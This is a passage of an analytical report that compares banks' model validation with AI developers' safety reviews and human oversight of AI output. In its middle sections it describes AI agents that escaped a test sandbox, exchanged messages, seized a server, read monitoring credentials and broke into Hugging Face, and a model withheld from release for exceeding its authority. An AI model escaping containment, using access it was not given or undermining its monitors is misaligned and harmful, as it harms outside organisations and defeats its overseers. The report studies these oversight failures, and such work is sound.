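*Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. This result supports measuring shared errors. However, the experiment did not involve bank validation, and its programmers had no reason to hide a fault, so it provides little evidence about whether a separate reporting line helps validators resist pressure.

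Neither the ECB's inspections nor the earlier studies of loan data and risk functions compare banks that have separate validation departments with banks that do not. A supervisor could test the effect of separation by giving the same scorecard, with ten planted errors, to validation teams inside and outside development departments and comparing how many errors each team found and reported. To test resistance to pressure, the experiment would also need managers who urged some of the teams to approve the scorecard.

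### Blocking, testing and second models

Validators may need the power to stop a bank from using a model they find faulty. JPMorgan used 40 disapproved models, which is evidence that an objection alone may not stop a bank, but the case does not show how much harm a veto would have prevented.

A veto also costs money when it delays a sound model. Suppose validators object to 20 models a year, each faulty model would lose the bank $1 million, and delaying a sound one costs $200,000. Blocking all 20 saves $10 million and costs $2 million if half of the objections are justified, but saves $1 million and costs $3.8 million if only one is. The Federal Reserve's exception for urgent business needs suggests that a bank could instead allow limited or closely monitored use.

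The evidence for testing before launch is better. The hospital tests of the sepsis model show that local data can reveal problems that a developer's figures do not. But they don't compare patients at hospitals that did and didn't test the model, so they don't measure how testing affects harm.

A challenger model is a second model that validators run on the same cases to see where the results differ. Such a comparison exposed AXA Rosenberg's coding error, but JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new model without one. A bank therefore needs a rule that requires the comparison and delays approval until someone has explained any large difference.

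A model used as a check also has to be different enough from the original. For example, Yorke's set-ups all used the same underlying model, and on 191 questions they all agreed with each other but not with the human coders. A bank that checks a language model with a reworded version of the same model could mistake shared errors for confirmation. A simpler model built from other data may be less accurate overall but more useful as a check.

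Outcomes analysis is probably the best way to detect errors in predictions, although in the German case one bank's yearly test could easily have missed a pattern that was clear in pooled data. The Federal Reserve recommends outcomes analysis where a model relies heavily on expert judgement. A bank could also use it to check whether validators' manual corrections made predictions more accurate.

### The evidence for each design

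The ratings below concern whether a design improves decisions, except where the last column names a narrower result.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement before advice, or another forcing design | Reviewers follow wrong advice | Buçinca and colleagues; *AI Watchdog* | Moderate for catching errors in short tasks; weak for total accuracy |
| Explanations and checks of separate requirements | Reviewers cannot see why an output is wrong | *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*; *From Text to Trust* | Moderate, but depends on the task |
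| Warnings about model errors | Reviewers trust the model too much | *Warning people about the risk of AI error* | Weak, from fictitious cases |
| Feedback on outcomes | Reviewers repeat mistakes | *Doctors vs. Algorithms* | Weak, with discouraging results |
| Smaller workload or more time | Reviewers rush | Waiting design in the meal experiment | Weak; caseload itself not varied |
| More readers for high-risk cases, at least one for every case | Reviewers spend scarce time on easy cases | MASAI trial | Strong for the whole package at one site |
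| Review of low-confidence outputs only | Reviewers cannot check everything | *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*; Yorke | Weak; the second study had no reviewers |
| Seeded tests | Nobody knows the catch rate | Cancers inserted into hospital screening; airport X-ray practice | Strong as a measurement; uncertain as a remedy |
| Separate reporting line for validators | Managers press for approval | JPMorgan and AXA Rosenberg investigations | Weak, from cases without a comparison group |
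| Power to block a model | Known faults stay in use | JPMorgan's disapproved models | Weak, from one bank |
| Testing before launch | A model fails on local cases | Silent tests of the sepsis model | Strong for finding faults; effect on harm unmeasured |
| Challenger model | Coding errors and doubtful assumptions | AXA Rosenberg's comparison of two versions | Weak to moderate, from individual cases |
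| Outcomes analysis | Biased predictions and drift | German loan data | Strong for finding errors in pooled data; weaker for one small organisation |

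## Safety review and human oversight at AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also test models before release and have people check what the models do. SR 26-2 gives them no template because it excludes generative and agentic AI. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's controls with a bank's because the company has published its rules for approving models and a detailed account of how its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

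### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. It will not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

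OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. Top management can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris that the committee, formed in May 2024, can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. The advisers who know most about the tests cannot block a model themselves. If management overrules them, the committee is the remaining check, and it has to learn of the disagreement in time to delay the release.

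OpenAI has since added earlier checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company also now asks for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, so the company has some choice about which ones the group sees.

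### How this differs from a bank's model-risk function

A bank's validators usually report outside the department that builds the model. OpenAI, by contrast, moved its safety department closer to research in July 2026. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and that the department now answers to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the change would give safety staff a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. He may be right, because testers who start just before launch have little time to get faults fixed. But the same vice president now has to weigh research progress against safety objections. The head of preparedness position, created to anticipate severe risks, still exists.

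Glaese has still held up research under the new arrangement. She told reporters in August that staff could not continue their work until their training runs met the company's new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is some evidence that she has the standing to object, though she did so after a public failure, when objecting was easier than usual.

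Validators at a bank know what a model is for because the bank's model inventory records its intended use. A general-purpose model may help one customer write a letter and another run a computer network. OpenAI's testers therefore cannot simply compare each use with an approved purpose, so they look for dangerous abilities, such as skill in hacking or biology.

AI developers also have far less outcome data than lenders. A large consumer lender sees enough defaults each year to test a predicted rate, whereas a developer hopes to see no serious attacks by its agents. If its testers run 1,000 independent tasks and see no dangerous action, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean up to 3,000 dangerous actions in a million tasks. The estimate is valid only if the test tasks resemble the real ones.

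The other large difference is outside supervision. The ECB can inspect a bank's models and restrict their use, whereas all three groups that decide on OpenAI's models are part of OpenAI. OpenAI does have some legal obligations, and in May it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the company describes its own Preparedness Framework, which it can change, as the foundation. In August, OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said the new version would be stricter.

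Finally, a bank can test a scorecard on old loans without refusing anyone credit, but a developer has to let an agent act in order to test it. The July intrusion happened during such a test.

### The July intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To see their full ability, it switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have and ran the models as agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents escaped the sandbox, used login details that other people had left exposed online, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking for material to help them with the test. Two models took part, and most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

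OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates below. The 16 July date and the 20 July date of OpenAI's realisation also draw on Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal software server, and others find such messages the next day | Nobody acts |
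| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees this and the messages; the activity continues |
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of the server | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' activity | Responders find the takeover, shut the server down and close the routes the agents used |
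| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents reach the internet again | Nobody acts |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and ends the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, not knowing who was behind it | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, unaware of its own role |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI finds suspicious activity in its own systems | It connects this to Hugging Face, tells the company and begins containment |
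| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI understood what had happened only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* adds that Hugging Face took two days to end the attack after detecting it.

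OpenAI staff had seen warning signs three times, first about 46 days before the break-in. The failure resembles JPMorgan's manual spreadsheets more than AXA Rosenberg's hidden coding error, because people found a weakness and the organisation did not fix it. Responders made repairs in early July, but these closed only particular routes. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were exchanging messages, and the agents found another way to do so within a day of the restart. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

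The intrusion also weakened the controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. An attacker who can reach the monitoring system may be able to defeat two controls at once. OpenAI's report lists independence between controls as one of its lessons.

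A stricter release decision would not have helped, because nobody had proposed to release the prototype. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating required safeguards before deployment, and only a Critical rating required them during development. A bank can face a similar problem when it uses a model before validation is complete, but an unvalidated scorecard does not try to get outside the bank's systems.

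Axios reports that in the weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's disclosure, on 30 July, covered breaches of three organisations and misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest case had gone unreported for roughly three months or more. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's failure prompted Anthropic to search its records, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

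### Faster alarms and a release held back

OpenAI now monitors all its most advanced training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Software first looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the whole record and decide whether to route it to a person for review.

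To test the system, OpenAI replayed the July activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But a replay is an easy test, because the engineers already knew what the incident looked like. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and in June the on-call staff received one and let the test continue.

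On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. A monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has also built a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on the researchers' own software.

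The escape reached human review within eighteen minutes, a great improvement on July. But this is a single incident that the system detected, so it doesn't show how often escapes go undetected. To estimate a catch rate, OpenAI would have to publish how many planted escapes its monitors miss. It could run these tests because it already has teams of models trying to break out of the sandbox. The false alarm rate also matters, since responders who see many false alarms may start dismissing alerts.

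OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that safety staff can stop something profitable. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

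Banks rarely disclose which models their validators reject, so a public case like this is unusual. It shows that review can stop a release, but not how often review misses a dangerous model. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether holding this one back was correct. OpenAI made the decision about two months after the intrusion, when another failure would have been very damaging. It is uncertain whether its reviewers would have had the same influence without a recent intrusion.

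### Developers who oversee software agents

Much everyday human review now consists of programmers checking code that an AI agent has written. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about this in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers limited what an agent could access, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, perhaps partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

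The developers found the agent's code hard to review because they had not written it and so understood it less well. Each time they asked for a correction, they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. One participant approved every line of code for serious projects, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. To save time, participants treated an agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, and the researchers relied on all 17 participants' descriptions of their habits instead of observing them.

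*Looks Fine to Me* examined what happens when passing tests are misleading. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but silently broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could detect this by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero.

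Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, a catch rate of 39%. The table shows where the rest got through.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not the broken one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
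| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

Participants did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but most of the failures came from checks that could not have revealed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. A manager would have learned almost nothing by asking these reviewers whether the code was correct.

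The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Either feedback or practice may explain the rise. More skilled programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. The catch rate also depended heavily on the task, ranging from 8% for one to 75% for another. Two thirds of the tasks contained some kind of defect, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a programmer whose agent is usually right.

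A better display of an AI agent's work may not be enough to make human reviewers more accurate. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they read the usual log of an agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

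### Review when code output doubles

Laboratory participants had as much time as they wanted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measures output in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

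| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. If the 89% human review rate still held in early 2025, about 110 of every 1,000 pull requests then went without it. By April 2026, the company was producing 3,100 pull requests in the time it had previously taken to produce 1,000, and roughly 990 of them had no human review. Reviewers commented on more pull requests in total, but each wrote about as many comments as before and approved the additional work without comment.

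He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later undid declined slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many repairs. AI review may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the lost human reviews may have caught little in the first place. Defects may also remain in the code. Developers undo a change only if someone notices the fault, so this measure has the same weakness as counting appeals.

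AI code review does not necessarily make human reviewers' workload easier to manage. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. Teams with the heaviest workloads may be the most likely to adopt it, which could hide a benefit. One company, StrongDM, has abandoned human code review and instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

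AI developers' code shows a milder version of this trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted each contributor appropriately, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate for contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Companies keep their most important training code private, and its review rates could be higher or lower.

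### AI reviewers checking AI work

If people cannot keep up, an AI reviewer might take over the routine checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested one on short financial briefs. Each brief contained nine figures for three companies, and some had one deliberate error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the correct figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours.

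Checking all nine figures thus took 27 minutes, and missing an error carried a penalty of 600 minutes. A full check is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs (27/600) contain an error. The reviewer followed this rule almost exactly when Lijo told it the true error rate, usually checking nothing at 2% and everything at 10% or more.

He then gave the model 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%. It caught every error when told the true rate. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. Those rates imply that it missed nine of the 12 errors. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model wrote that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

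This reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, unlike people with automation bias, who defer to a wrong figure even after seeing evidence against it. It failed because it used a false number when doing what its instructions implied. An organisation that relies on such a reviewer therefore needs to measure the drafting model's error rate by checking a random sample, and to repeat this when the model changes.

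The experiment tested one model on one kind of task, and its single author prepared it with help from the same family of models. The checking was also unusually easy, since nine lookups were certain to expose any error. When Lijo planted no errors, the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made none in 140 briefs. Having its drafts reviewed then cost 2.2 times as much as letting the stronger model write the briefs alone, and brought no benefit. The reviewer and drafter also came from the same developer, so they might miss the same errors on harder work.

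In longer tasks, finding evidence of an error and acting on it can be separate problems. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent noticed and corrected a mistake. An AI model classified the runs, though the researchers compared its results with earlier human labels. They suggest giving the unused evidence to a judge that did not take part in the task.

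### Checks from outside the company

Outside organisations have examined OpenAI's work, but mostly on terms the company set. After the July intrusion, OpenAI's board committee oversaw its review, according to OpenAI (2026). The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help confirm its findings and asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to assess the agents' behaviour.

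Their 91-page analysis was more than twice as long as OpenAI's own report. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A bank supervisor investigating a loss would choose the period itself. The week OpenAI chose covers how the agents cooperated and broke in, but leaves out all three occasions when staff saw warning signs and the six days after the attack when OpenAI did not notice it. The outside reviewers could therefore explain the agents' conduct much better than the failure of human oversight, for which the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

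Outsiders also test some models before release. In August, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra, its next major model, for hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version before release. It reported its results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI had begun giving customers access, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but customers and the public could not consider them before the launch.
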